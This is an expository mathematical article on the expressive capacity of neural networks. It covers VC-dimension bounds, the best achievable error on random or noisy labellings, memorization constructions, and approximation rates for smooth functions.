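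The construction requires great precision, since each row's weight needs B binary digits. Because ReLU networks compute continuous functions, they cannot jump from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and must instead use a steep ramp that fits between neighbouring fractions. The ramp's slope is 2^(B+2), or about 4.2 million for 20 columns. A weight in the usual 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, so it can store at most 53 labels this way.

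Any other construction would also need many bits per weight. W weights with an average of b bits each have at most 2^(bW) settings, and shattering v points requires at least 2^v settings, so b must be at least v/W. A VC dimension of order WL log(W/L) therefore requires an average of order L log(W/L) bits per weight.

Bartlett and colleagues also show that this method cannot give a larger lower bound. Reading the last of B digits amounts to distinguishing odd from even numbers between 0 and 2^B − 1, so the output must alternate 2^B − 1 times. A piecewise linear network has enough pieces for this only if B is at most of order L log(W/L), and the network can store at most W rows. For units of degree 2 or more, a gap remains between this lower bound and the upper bounds of order WL² + WL log W and WU.

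### Domains with far fewer labellings

All these lower bounds use favourable domains. For a threshold unit with 100 binary inputs and a domain of 2^50 points, the general upper bound on capacity is about 4,476 bits. If 50 of the inputs never vary, their weights only add to the bias, and Xie's formula for the other 50 gives about 2,287 bits. Baldi and Vershynin prove that on any domain of m binary points the capacity exceeds (log₂ m)²/16, which is about 156 bits here.

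Real-valued inputs can give fewer labellings, because they can all lie on a line, where a single threshold unit produces only 2m labellings. Hidden layers raise this number, but much less than the general bounds allow. For example, the million data points for the earlier network, with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units, could all lie on a line. If the units are threshold units, each one in the first layer switches at most once along the line, and later layers cannot add any changes, so the label changes at most 30 times. There are about 2^491 labellings with at most 30 changes, whereas the general bound for this network was 2^25,400.

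If the units are ReLUs, the 30 in the first layer divide the line into at most 31 pieces, and the second layer divides each of these into at most 31. The output is linear on each of these 961 or fewer pieces, so the label changes at most 961 times. This limits the count to about 2^11,000, compared with the layerwise bound of 2^60,100.

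## How well can a network match an arbitrary labelling?

A network that produces N labellings of the domain matches only those N exactly, but it may come close to many others. If a fair coin decides the label of each of the m points, all 2^m labellings are equally likely, and a classifier chosen before the tosses has an average error rate of 50%. Choosing the weights after seeing the labels lowers the error, but only slightly if the network is small relative to the domain. For example, the ReLU network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units has a best error rate of at least about 36% on nearly every labelling of a million points. There are two ways to prove such a bound, and N is the only property of the network that either uses.

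### A bound from coin tosses

For a fixed classifier, let S be the number of points where it agrees with the random labelling minus the number where it disagrees. S is a sum of m independent terms, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The error rate is at most 1/2 − ε exactly when S is at least 2εm.

For any t > 0, the average of exp(tS) is (cosh t)^m, where cosh t is the average of e^t and e^(−t). Comparing power series term by term gives cosh t ≤ exp(t²/2), so the average of exp(tS) is at most exp(mt²/2). Whenever S ≥ 2εm, exp(tS) is at least exp(2εmt), so the probability of this event is at most

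exp(mt²/2 − 2εmt).

Setting t = 2ε minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2mε²), a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. On 1,000 points, for example, a fixed classifier has an error rate of 40% or less with probability at most e^(−20), or about two in a billion.

The network can choose among N labellings. The probability that at least one of them has an error rate of 1/2 − ε or less is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, N × exp(−2mε²). This is tiny once 2mε² exceeds ln N by a modest margin. For nearly every labelling, the best error rate is therefore at least about

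1/2 − √(ln N / (2m)).

The layerwise bound for the example was 60,100 bits, so ln N is at most about 41,700 and the formula gives 35.6%. An error rate only slightly lower, 35% or less, is possible for at most one labelling in 10^1,400. With threshold units instead of ReLUs, the count is at most 25,400 bits and the best error rate is at least about 40.6%. No training method can do better, because the bounds already assume the best possible weights.

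### Counting the labellings within reach

The second proof counts corners of the cube of labellings. A labelling lies within error rate q of a given classifier if the two disagree on at most qm points. For q ≤ 1/2, the number of such labellings is at most 2^(m·h(q)), where

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the binary entropy of q. To prove this, consider a coin that lands heads with probability q. A particular sequence of m tosses with k heads has probability q^k (1 − q)^(m−k). If k ≤ qm, this is at least q^(qm) (1 − q)^(m−qm), which equals 2^(−m·h(q)), because heads are no more likely than tails. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(m·h(q)) of them.

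All N classifiers together therefore have at most N × 2^(m·h(q)) labellings within error rate q. To reach half of the 2^m labellings, the network needs

log₂ N ≥ m(1 − h(q)) − 1.

If the network only has to reach one labelling in a million, the requirement falls by about 19 more bits, which hardly matters on a large domain. The table gives the requirement in bits per data point, alongside the weaker requirement from Hoeffding's inequality.

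| Error rate q | Bits per point, 1 − h(q) | Bits per point from Hoeffding | Total bits for a million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 919,000 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 531,000 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 189,000 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 29,000 |

Accepting errors on 1% of the points saves 8% of the bits, while accepting 10% saves almost half. The bounds from the two proofs differ most when q is small and are nearly equal when q is close to 50%. For the example network, which has 0.06 bits per point, the entropy bound gives 35.7% instead of 35.6%.

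A bound that uses only N cannot be much better than this. If we pick N labellings at random and qm is a whole number, each lies within error rate q of a given target with probability at least 2^(m·h(q))/((m + 1)2^m). For a million points, a log₂ N about 40 above m(1 − h(q)) is therefore enough for the N labellings to include one within error rate q of nearly every possible target.

However, the labellings that a network produces are not scattered at random, and many are almost identical. On a row of m = 1,000,000 points, a threshold unit produces two million labellings, so the Hoeffding bound on the best error rate is 49.7%. But moving the threshold by one gap changes only one label, so the many positions add little choice. As in a random walk, the best position gains of order √m points over chance, and the best error rate is typically about 49.9%. Finding the actual best error requires studying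 the family more closely. Statisticians measure the average best fit to random labels by the Rademacher complexity. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) relates this quantity to the lowest energy of certain physical models for several simple kinds of synthetic data.

### The number of weights required

The simplest bound by Bartlett and colleagues for ReLU networks was N ≤ (4eLm)^(L̄W), and the effective depth L̄ is at most L. To come within error rate q of most labellings, a network therefore needs roughly

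W ≥ m(1 − h(q)) / (L log₂(4eLm)).

The last column of the next table instead uses the storage bound 2^(32W), which applies to a fixed architecture of any depth with 32-bit weights.

| Error rate on a million points | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers | 32-bit weights, any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,500 | 13,400 | 3,700 | 31,300 |
| 1% | 18,900 | 12,300 | 3,400 | 28,700 |
| 10% | 10,900 | 7,100 | 2,000 | 16,600 |
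| 25% | 3,900 | 2,500 | 710 | 5,900 |
| 40% | 600 | 390 | 110 | 910 |

A network needs at least this many weights, but this many may not be enough. With 32-bit weights, the last column is the strictest in every row, so extra layers do not lower the requirement unless the weights have more bits.

The layerwise bound gives a better result for a particular architecture. Widening each hidden layer of the example from 30 to 100 units gives the network 12,301 weights and biases and lowers the minimum error rate for nearly every labelling from 36% to about 16%. The network would need at least 185 units in each hidden layer to match most labellings exactly.

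If we keep the network fixed and enlarge the domain, the minimum error rate rises. With 30 units per hidden layer and weights of unlimited precision, it is about 12% on 100,000 points, 36% on a million, 45% on ten million and 48% on a hundred million. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, so it becomes an ever smaller fraction of the number of labels.

### The bounds of Kůrková and Sanguineti

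Kůrková and Sanguineti (2017) used the same sum over classifiers to study networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. They measured the error between a labelling f and a classifier g by summing |f(x) − g(x)|. Each disagreement contributes 2, so the sum is 2m times the error rate and averages m. In 2025 they used the normalised squared distance, which is four times the error rate and averages 2. Converted to error rates, both theorems agree with the bound above.

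| Measure of error | Average for random labels | Margin | Probability for one classifier, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1/2 | ε | exp(−2mε²) |
| Absolute differences, divided by m | 1 | λ = 2ε | exp(−mλ²/2) |
| Normalised squared distance | 2 | λ = 4ε | exp(−mλ²/8) |

The 2017 theorem also covers Euclidean distance, but that part needs a correction. The distance between two labellings is at most 2√m, so it cannot be close to m on a large domain. The statement should use the squared distance, whose average is 2m.

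To apply the theorem, Kůrková and Sanguineti combined it with their count for one hidden layer, an inequality that holds on large domains despite the gap in its proof. They concluded that almost no labelling allows an error rate below (1 − λ)/2 if the number of hidden units is at most

λ²m / (6(d + 2) ln m).

For a million points with 20 entries each and λ = 1/2, the condition holds for networks with up to 137 hidden units, so these networks have an error rate of at least 25% on nearly every labelling. The condition is stricter than necessary, partly because its derivation uses an exponent of mλ²/4 instead of mλ²/2. Multiplying the single-unit counts and applying the entropy bound gives the same conclusion for up to about 530 units.

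If d is fixed and the number of units is a power of ln m, the condition holds on every sufficiently large domain. It is also informative when the domain consists of all strings of d bits, so that d grows with the domain. For nearly every Boolean function of 30 bits, it implies that every network with up to about 67,000 hidden units has an error rate of at least 25%.

Their 2025 paper proves a similar result for any family with finite VC dimension. On large domains, the normalised squared distance is at least 2 − m^(−1/4) for almost all labellings. On a million points, this would mean an error rate of at least 49.2%. But the proof requires ln N to be well below √m/8, which is 125 for a million points, and ln N exceeds that even for a single threshold unit with 20 inputs. For the example network, the result only becomes informative above about 500 billion points.

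### Real-valued outputs

So far the output has been a label. Many networks are instead trained to produce a real number close to −1 or +1. Kůrková and Sanguineti carry the bound over with a simple inequality. For a labelling f and any real-valued function g,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ½ |f(x) − sign g(x)|.

If the sign of g(x) is correct, the right-hand side is 0. If it is wrong, the right-hand side is 1, and g(x) is at least 1 away from f(x) because g(x) is zero or has the opposite sign. Averaging over the domain shows that the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both at least the error rate of the sign. For nearly every labelling, the example network with a real-valued output therefore has a mean squared error of at least about 0.36.

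This bound is probably far from the true minimum. A network that outputs 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of 1 on every labelling, and a small network may not be able to do much better on random labels.

### Networks that match every labelling

These limits are consistent with the universal approximation theorems, under which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, because those theorems place no limit on the number of hidden units. On a finite domain the match can be exact, since a network with m threshold units and a linear output can reproduce any real values at m distinct points.

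To prove it, we choose a direction along which no two points have the same coordinate, and number the points in order of that coordinate. The first hidden unit outputs +1 at every point, and unit j, for j from 2 to m, switches from −1 to +1 between points j − 1 and j. Only unit j changes between these two points, so the network's output changes by twice unit j's output weight. We set that weight to half the required change, then choose the first unit's output weight to give the correct value at the first point.

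Kůrková and Sanguineti prove the result using boundaries tangent to spheres with a common centre. Their argument works only if the centre is far from the data, but they assume only that it lies outside the convex hull of the data. In *Limitations of Shallow Networks*, Kůrková (2020) describes a more general condition due to Yoshifusa Ito. If the outputs of some m units on the m data points form an invertible matrix, solving m linear equations gives output weights for any target values. Sigmoid units and units that compute Gaussian bumps satisfy this condition.

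The construction does not need a threshold unit between two neighbouring points with the same label. A random labelling changes about m/2 times along the chosen direction, so it still needs about half a million units for a million points. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that about m/d hidden threshold units can produce any labelling if the points are in general position. His construction divides the points with the rarer label into groups of d and encloses each group between two parallel boundaries that are very close together. For a million points with 20 entries each, this takes 50,000 hidden units and about 1.1 million weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs 2m + d weights and biases: d weights for a shared direction, m biases and m output weights.

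All these constructions use at least about one weight per point, whereas the count requires only about 20,500 weights for a two-layer ReLU network. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that deep networks can come close to the limit set by the count. The paper's network has width 12 and of order √m weights, up to logarithmic factors, if d is fixed and the points are not extremely close together.

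The network first projects the points onto a line and stretches them until their whole-number parts all differ. It then divides them, in order, into roughly √m blocks. For each block, the weights store two long whole numbers, one listing the positions of the block's points and the other listing their labels. Given an input, the network finds its block, reads the stored positions in turn, and outputs the label for the matching position. The proof of the lower bound on the VC dimension used a similar way of reading digits, but only for specially chosen points.

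If the depth is limited to L, the networks of Vardi and colleagues need about m/L weights, again up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the formula above for q = 0. In *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, Yang and Yang (2026) construct networks in which a larger width allows a smaller depth, and vice versa. For suitable choices, a product of width and depth of order √m is enough.

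The weights need many digits, as in the lower bound on the VC dimension. Vardi and colleagues prove that their construction uses close to the fewest digits possible.

However, no single architecture of this kind can handle every domain. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network of standard units needs at least (m − 1)/2 adjustable weights to shatter every set of m points in general position. The counting argument concerns one domain at a time, so it cannot give this stronger bound. The deep constructions avoid Sontag's limit by assuming a minimum distance between points. According to Yang and Yang, on the order of m weights are again necessary if that distance can be exponentially small in m.

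Exact constructions also give approximate ones. If a network reproduces 80% of the labels and gives every remaining point whichever label is more common among them, its error rate is at most 10%. This takes 0.8 bits per point, compared with the minimum of 0.53 for that error rate.

### Which labellings are hard?

"Almost every labelling" refers to a share of the 2^m labellings, each counted equally, so the exceptions can still be extremely numerous. For a million points, any single classifier is within an error rate of 35% on more than 10^281,000 labellings, a negligible share of the roughly 10^301,030 that exist. A labelling from a practical task may well be among the exceptions, because its labels, unlike coin tosses, are related to the inputs. The result can change completely if some labellings are more probable than others.

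The counting argument also doesn't identify any hard labelling. Kůrková compares this with coding theory, where random error-correcting codes are nearly always good but explicit good codes are difficult to construct. The same difficulty arises for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Counting shows that almost every Boolean function needs an enormous circuit, but for decades the known lower bounds for explicit problems of this kind grew only linearly with input size. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an OpenAI model proved the first faster-growing bound in November 2026, for deciding whether all items in a list are different.

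For networks with one hidden layer, Kůrková gives explicit functions with a weaker kind of hardness. Suppose such a network has threshold units and a linear output that equals the labelling f exactly, and let q* be the lowest error rate that any single threshold unit has on f. The product of the network's output and f then averages 1 over the domain. This average is also the sum of each hidden unit's output weight times its correlation with f, which is at most 1 − 2q* in absolute value. The absolute output weights must therefore add up to at least 1/(1 − 2q*). If even the best threshold unit has an error rate close to 50% on f, the network needs many units or large output weights.

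One such function takes two strings of k bits and labels them +1 if both have a 1 in an even number of positions. The labels form a Hadamard matrix, a square array of −1s and +1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their entries. Kůrková shows that the absolute values of the output weights must add up to at least 2^(k/2)/k, or about 26,000 for k = 40. For a random labelling of the same domain, which has 2^80 points, the Hoeffding bound for a single threshold unit gives about 12 billion.

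A network with two hidden layers of k threshold units each can compute this function. The first layer tests each position for a pair of 1s. Unit j of the second layer tests whether there are at least j such pairs, and the output unit adds these results with alternating signs. For k = 40, the network has 80 hidden units.

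## What changes when some labellings are more likely than others?

If all 2^m labellings are equally likely, the best error rate of a small network on a large domain is close to 50%. In practical tasks, some labels are much more likely than others, and the best error rate can be far lower. The count N still limits how low the error rate can be if the labels at different points are independent, but if they are dependent, even a family with a very small count can match every likely target exactly.

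### Independent labels with unequal probabilities

Kůrková and Sanguineti, in *Probabilistic Bounds on Complexity of Networks Computing Binary Classification Tasks*, assume that each point xᵢ of the domain has the label +1 with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the other points. The probability of a whole labelling is then the product of the probabilities of its m labels. The uniform case is pᵢ = 1/2 for every point. In their medical example, each point is a list of symptoms, and some symptoms make a diagnosis likely while others make it unlikely. They keep this model in their 2023 and 2025 papers.

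A classifier h is wrong on xᵢ with probability 1 − pᵢ if it outputs +1 and pᵢ if it outputs −1. The mean error of h is the average of these probabilities over the domain. Let μ be the smallest mean error of any classifier in the family, and let h* be a classifier that attains it. We can choose h* from the probabilities alone, before seeing the target.

The labelling that gives every point its more likely label, which we call the usual labelling, has the smallest mean error. Each point xᵢ where a classifier differs from the usual labelling adds |2pᵢ − 1|/m to the classifier's mean error, so the increase is largest where the label is most predictable.

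### McDiarmid's inequality

We now need to know how far the error rate for a random target can be from its mean. Suppose that Z₁, …, Z_m are independent random variables, and that changing Zᵢ alone changes the value of a function φ by at most cᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality states that, for any t > 0, φ is at least t above its mean with probability at most

exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + c_m²)).

The same bound holds for values at least t below the mean. Colin McDiarmid published the result in 1989, and Devroye (1991) presents it as an extension of Hoeffding's inequality from sums to more complicated functions.

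Hsu's *McDiarmid's Inequality* (2024) gives a short proof that reveals the variables one at a time and updates the expected value of φ after each. The update at step i averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. So, for any s > 0, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp(s × update) by exp(s²cᵢ²/8), and the rest follows as in the proof for coin tosses.

The proof uses independence to bound the length of the interval. If revealing Zᵢ changed the probabilities of the later variables, a single step could change the expected value of φ by much more than cᵢ.

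### The two sides of the bound

If φ is the error rate of a fixed classifier, then changing one label of the target changes φ by exactly 1/m, so the squares of the m constants add up to 1/m. The probability that the error rate is ε or more above its mean is therefore at most exp(−2mε²), and the same bound holds for the probability that it is ε or more below.

The best error rate in the family cannot exceed the error rate of h*. It is therefore at least μ + ε with probability at most

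exp(−2mε²).

This bound does not involve N, because it concerns only one classifier.

For the best error rate to be μ − ε or less, at least one of the N labellings must have an error rate that is ε or more below its own mean. Adding up the N probabilities gives at most

N × exp(−2mε²).

For nearly every target, the best error rate therefore lies between about μ − √(ln N / (2m)) and μ. When μ = 1/2, the lower limit equals the one for uniformly random labels.

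The best error rate in a family of classifiers is nearly the same for almost all targets, even when N is large. Changing one label changes every classifier's error rate by 1/m, so it changes the smallest of them by at most 1/m, and McDiarmid's inequality applies to the best error rate directly. On 100 million points, the best error rate of any family is within 0.05 percentage points of its mean, except with probability at most 2e^(−50). When N is small, the mean is also close to μ. Kůrková and Sanguineti describe approximation errors as "almost deterministic" when N is small enough, but the concentration around the mean does not require a small N.

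The 2023 theorem states its bound for a deviation of λ between the sum of absolute differences and its mean, but its proof establishes the bound for a deviation of mλ. For a single classifier and a million fair-coin labels, the stated version implies that the sum is almost always within 0.045 of its mean, when it typically differs from its mean by about a thousand. The 2025 theorem has the correct exponent for its measure of error. Both papers omit a factor of 2 from the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality, but this does not matter here because each side of the theorem needs only one direction of the inequality.

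### An example with predictable labels

Suppose each point takes its usual label with probability 0.9, and the usual labelling belongs to the family. Every classifier is wrong at each point with probability at least 0.1, so μ = 10%.

For the same ReLU network, with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units, but now on 100 million points, the layerwise bound on the count is about 85,200 bits. So ln N is at most about 59,100, and √(ln N / (2m)) is at most about 1.7 percentage points. The best error rate therefore lies between about 8.3% and 10% for nearly every target. The probability that it is 8.2% or less is below 10^(−2,400), and the probability that it is 10.05% or more is at most e^(−50). If the weights have 32 bits each, the storage bound is smaller and raises the lower limit to 8.7%.

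We can narrow the range further, because McDiarmid's inequality does not use the fact that these labels vary less than fair coin tosses. The number of errors that h* makes has a binomial distribution. For q below 0.1, its error rate is q or less with probability at most exp(−mD), where

D = q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9)

is the relative entropy between error probabilities of q and 0.1. Every other classifier is at least as likely to be wrong at each point, so the same bound holds for all N. Setting mD equal to ln N gives the last column of the table.

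| Points m | Lower limit from McDiarmid's inequality | Lower limit from relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | 2.6% |
| 10 million | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 100 million | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 billion | 9.4% | 9.7% |

As the domain grows, choosing the weights after seeing the target gains less over always using h*. On a million points, McDiarmid's inequality gives no lower limit because √(ln N / (2m)) is larger than μ.

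Kůrková and Sanguineti let the margin shrink as the domain grows, so their result applies only to larger domains. For ReLU networks, their 2023 result requires the effective depth times the number of weights, L̄W, to be less than √m/(ln(4m) + 1). For the example network, L̄W is 3,781, so the domain must have at least about nine billion points.

### One function for nearly all targets

Kůrková and Sanguineti conclude that if μ is small, the single function h* approximates almost all targets well. This follows from the upper side of the bound, since h* does not depend on the target. The example has roughly 2^46,900,000 typical targets. Two independent targets disagree on about 18% of the points, but each disagrees with h* on only about 10%.

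If μ is large and N is small, almost every target has a large best error. The network then suits the task only if the labels are predictable enough and its family contains a function close to the usual labelling. Kůrková and Sanguineti infer from the success of deep networks that tasks in many applications have highly non-uniform distributions.

The subtitle of the 2025 paper, "Pro and Contra", refers to two effects of finite VC dimension. A count that grows only polynomially keeps training error close to true error, which is the advantage. Kůrková and Sanguineti point out a drawback: the same slow growth keeps the best approximation error close to μ, even when μ is large. Every family on a fixed domain has finite VC dimension, so the strength of the second effect depends on the size of ln N relative to m.

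The severity of this disadvantage depends on why μ is large. One possible reason is that no classifier in the family is close to the usual labelling. In the example, if the best classifier differs from the usual labelling on 5% of the points, μ is 14% instead of 10%. A larger or better-chosen family can remove the extra four percentage points.

The other possible reason is that the labels are unpredictable. A larger family can then reduce the error only by storing exceptions to the usual labelling. To reach an error rate of 5% on most targets in the example, the network would need a count of at least about 2.4 million bits, 28 times the bound for the current network. Since the labels are independent, the stored exceptions would not help predict the labels of other points. A small count therefore limits accuracy on the given domain, but in this case it does not rule out any regularity that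 the network could have used elsewhere.

### When labels depend on one another

The product model allows regularities that are the same for every target, because the probabilities pᵢ can depend on the inputs in any way. It excludes regularities that vary from one target to another, because once we know the probabilities, we learn nothing more about the labels on one half of the domain by seeing the labels on the other half.

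Suppose instead that we draw the targets from the family itself, for example by choosing the network's weights at random. The best error rate is then zero for every target, however small N is.

The best error rate a family can achieve depends on whether the labels are independent, even when the family, its count N and the probability of each label stay the same. Consider a threshold unit on a row of a million points, with +1 always to the right of the switch, so that N = 1,000,001. If all positions of the switch are equally likely, the probability of +1 rises steadily from almost 0 at the left end to almost 1 at the right end. The best single classifier switches in the middle and has a mean error of 25%, but the family's best error rate is always zero because the family contains every target. If we instead draw the labels independently with the same probabilities, the family's best error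 rate is between about 24.7% and 25% for nearly every target.

The upper side of the theorem fails here too. The error rate of the classifier that switches in the middle is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50%, whereas with independent labels it is almost always within 0.3 percentage points of 25%. Changing one label still changes an error rate by only one millionth. But learning that the middle point has the label +1 also reveals the labels of all the points to its right, so one step of the proof can change the expected error rate greatly.

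A target combines shared structure with independent noise if we choose a labelling at random from the example network's family and then reverse each label independently with probability 0.1. Given the chosen labelling, the product model applies, with that labelling as the usual one. On 100 million points, the best error rate is again between about 8.3% and 10% for nearly every target, but the best classifier now depends on the target. If a labelling and its reversal are equally likely to be chosen, each label on its own is a fair coin toss. A product model with those probabilities would treat the labels as independent and give a best error rate of at least about 48%.

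The theorem is therefore better suited to a single task with noisy labels than to a collection of different tasks. Even with a small count, the network can represent each task in a collection well if the family contains a suitable function for each.

### How much dependence the theorem can tolerate

In their 2023 paper, Kůrková and Sanguineti call independence essential to most theorems of this kind. They acknowledge that real applications often involve some dependence, which is much harder to analyse.

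Kůrková and Sanguineti had already studied a weak form of it in *Correlations of random classifiers on large data sets* (2021), where they replace McDiarmid's condition with one on expected values. They again reveal the labels in order. The new condition requires that, once the first i − 1 labels are known, changing label i from −1 to +1 changes the expected value of each later label by at most b/(m − i − 1). The total effect on the later labels is then about b at most.

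In terms of error rates, their bound for a fixed classifier is

exp(−8mε² / (2 + b)²).

When b = 0, this is the bound for independent labels. In general, the margin is 1 + b/2 times as large as it is for independent labels. If b = 2 and the smallest mean error is still 10%, the lower limit for the example network on 100 million points falls from 8.3% to 6.6%.

The condition is strict because it requires each label to have only a small effect on every later one. Suppose that each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. The first label then changes the expected value of the second by 0.4, so b would have to be about 0.4m, and the bound would be useless. But the effect shrinks quickly, to 0.08 for the third label and 0.016 for the fourth, and its total over all later labels is only 0.5. The more general inequality behind the theorem uses only this total, and it gives a margin just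 25% wider than for independent labels. Short-range dependence of this kind therefore leaves the conclusion almost unchanged.

For the threshold unit with a random switch, the total effect is of the same order as the size of the domain. If the first point has the label +1, so do all the others. The required b is close to 2(m − 2), which is large enough for any distribution. Kůrková and Sanguineti point out that their bound does not guarantee concentration in this general case.

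The 2021 paper also relates independence to the "naive Bayes" assumption, which has worked well in sorting texts by subject since the 1960s. The usual assumption is that, within a given class, the presence of one word in a text is unrelated to the presence of another. Because this concerns the features of a single input, its success does not show that the labels of different inputs are independent.

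The count also gives a limit that does not require independence. Suppose that no single labelling has a probability above 2^(−k). The family has at most N × 2^(m·h(q)) labellings within error rate q, where h(q) is the binary entropy, so the best error rate is q or less with probability at most

N × 2^(m·h(q) − k).

In the example with 90% predictable labels, k is about 15.2 million bits. This bound then gives a minimum error rate of about 2.2%, compared with 9.0% from relative entropy. For the random switch, 2^k equals N, so the bound correctly allows an error rate of zero. For the example network to match at least half of all targets exactly on 100 million points, some labelling must have a probability of at least about 2^(−85,200), however the labels depend on one another.

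## What does the count say about approximating smooth functions and smooth class boundaries?

The count concerns finitely many points, but it also limits how accurately a network can approximate functions on a continuous domain. A smooth function can rise or dip slightly at each of many separate places, independently of the others. A network that can closely approximate all such functions must be able to produce every combination of rises and dips, and its VC dimension limits the number of places where it can do this.

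### The bump argument

Let the inputs fill the unit cube, so that each of an input's d entries lies between 0 and 1. A real-valued function on the cube has smoothness s if its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. For s = 1, we only require that the function's values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs.

We can divide the d-dimensional unit cube into K equal boxes with sides of length r = K^(−1/d), and put a bump in each box that falls to zero at the edges. Shrinking a bump to fit its box multiplies its derivatives of order s by r^(−s), so they stay below 1 only if the bump's height is at most of order r^s = K^(−s/d). Each bump can point up or down, which gives 2^K functions, all of smoothness s.

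Suppose that a network family can approximate each of these functions with an error below the bump height at every point. At the centre of each box, the network's output then has the same sign as the bump. The signs of the outputs give all 2^K labellings of the K centres, so the family shatters them and K is at most the VC dimension v. If we use v + 1 or more boxes, the family must therefore fail on at least one of the functions. The worst-case error is at least of order v^(−s/d), and for ReLU networks, whose VC dimension is at most of order WL log W, it is at least of order

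(WL log W)^(−s/d).

Approximating smooth functions accurately requires a large VC dimension, but a large VC dimension does not guarantee accurate approximation. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, point out that the functions cos(ax) have infinite VC dimension but approximate most continuous functions badly.

### An error of 0.01 in the plane

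For d = 2 and s = 1, the bumps can be cones of slope 1. A cone in a box of side 1/k has height 1/(2k), which is just above 0.01 for k = 49. A network family that approximates every function of smoothness 1 to within 0.01 must therefore shatter 49² = 2,401 points. The proof by Shen and colleagues gives 22² = 484 points because it uses bumps half as high, which also suit rougher functions, and leaves a safety margin.

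The simplest form of the layerwise bound implies that a network needs at least 77 weights to shatter 2,401 points if it has two layers, and at least 50 if it has three. If each weight has 32 bits, the network needs at least 76 weights at any depth.

The obvious construction is far larger than the lower bound. It divides each side of the square into 71 intervals and interpolates linearly between the function's values at the 72² = 5,184 grid points, which keeps the error below 0.01. A ReLU network can do this by adding up one spike-shaped function per grid point. Each spike takes about two dozen weights, so the network uses roughly 125,000 in total. The lower bound is therefore a poor estimate of the size needed for a particular error, but it is more useful for showing how fast that size must grow as the error shrinks.

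The number of boxes grows like (1/error)^(d/s), so for a fixed smoothness s it grows exponentially with the dimension d. With 20 inputs instead of two, the same cones give 49^20, or about 6 × 10^33, points, and even the deepest ReLU network would need more than 10^16 weights. Extra smoothness offsets extra dimensions because the exponent is the ratio d/s.

### What depth can gain

If the number of layers is fixed, the bound on the error falls roughly like W^(−s/d). If the depth grows in proportion to W, the bound falls like W^(−2s/d), because the VC dimension can then be of order W². *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) shows that, for s = 1, networks can achieve every rate in this range. An error of order W^(−p), with p between 1/d and 2/d, requires a depth of order W^(pd−1), up to a logarithmic factor, and a depth of this order is also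 enough.

The table shows the consequences for two inputs.

| Error falls like | Depth grows like | Weights for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| W^(−1/2) | constant | 100 times as many |
| W^(−3/4) | W^(1/2) | about 22 times as many |
| W^(−1) | W | 10 times as many |

Interpolation on a grid gives the slowest rate. For the faster rates, Yarotsky first interpolates coarsely on about W patches and then corrects the result on a finer grid. Within a patch, the remaining error has only finitely many possible shapes at the required accuracy, and a single weight encodes the closest one in its digits. Each patch contains about W^(pd−1) cells of the finer grid, and the weight needs a number of digits of this order. Later layers read the digits in sequence, so the depth must grow at the same rate.

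This method has two drawbacks. A 1989 theorem of Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli shows that the weights cannot depend continuously on the target function whenever p is greater than 1/d, so a tiny change in the target can require a jump in the weights. The weights also need more digits as the network grows. Shattering K points takes at least K/W bits per weight on average, and at the fastest rate K is of order W², so each weight needs of order W bits. Siegel (2022) makes the same point in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* using metric entropy, which measures how accurately a given number of bits can describe any function in a class. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the error cannot fall faster than W^(−s/d) at any depth.

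The constants are also large. Shen and colleagues give an explicit error bound for every width and depth. For an error of 0.01 in the plane, the smallest network their theorem provides has about 80 billion weights, compared with 125,000 for plain interpolation. The faster rate leads to fewer weights than interpolation only at much smaller errors.

The upper and lower bounds now give the same rate in most cases. For s at most 1, the result of Shen and colleagues is optimal up to a constant factor when either the width or the depth is fixed. When both grow, a gap remains only if the width is above some constant but below a small power of the depth. *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (2019) extended Yarotsky's range of rates to every s, and *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) came close to the bound in width and depth together. *Approximation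 in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) reached the rate (W/log W)^(−2s/d) for functions whose derivatives are bounded only in an average sense.

Siegel removed the remaining logarithm for networks of fixed width 25d + 31. The theorem covers nearly every way of averaging the derivatives, combined with nearly every way of averaging the error, for which approximation is possible. If the error also includes the first derivatives, *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives* (2023) gives a similar rate with s − 1 in place of s.

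*The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* proves that the error of networks with periodic units can fall much faster, exponentially in a power of W. This does not contradict the bump argument, because networks with sine units can have infinite VC dimension.

### From the worst point to the average

A network with a small average error can still be far off at some points, so it may have the wrong sign at some of the centres, and at different centres for different targets. Approximating all 2^K bump functions well on average therefore does not imply that the family shatters the centres, and the argument above fails.

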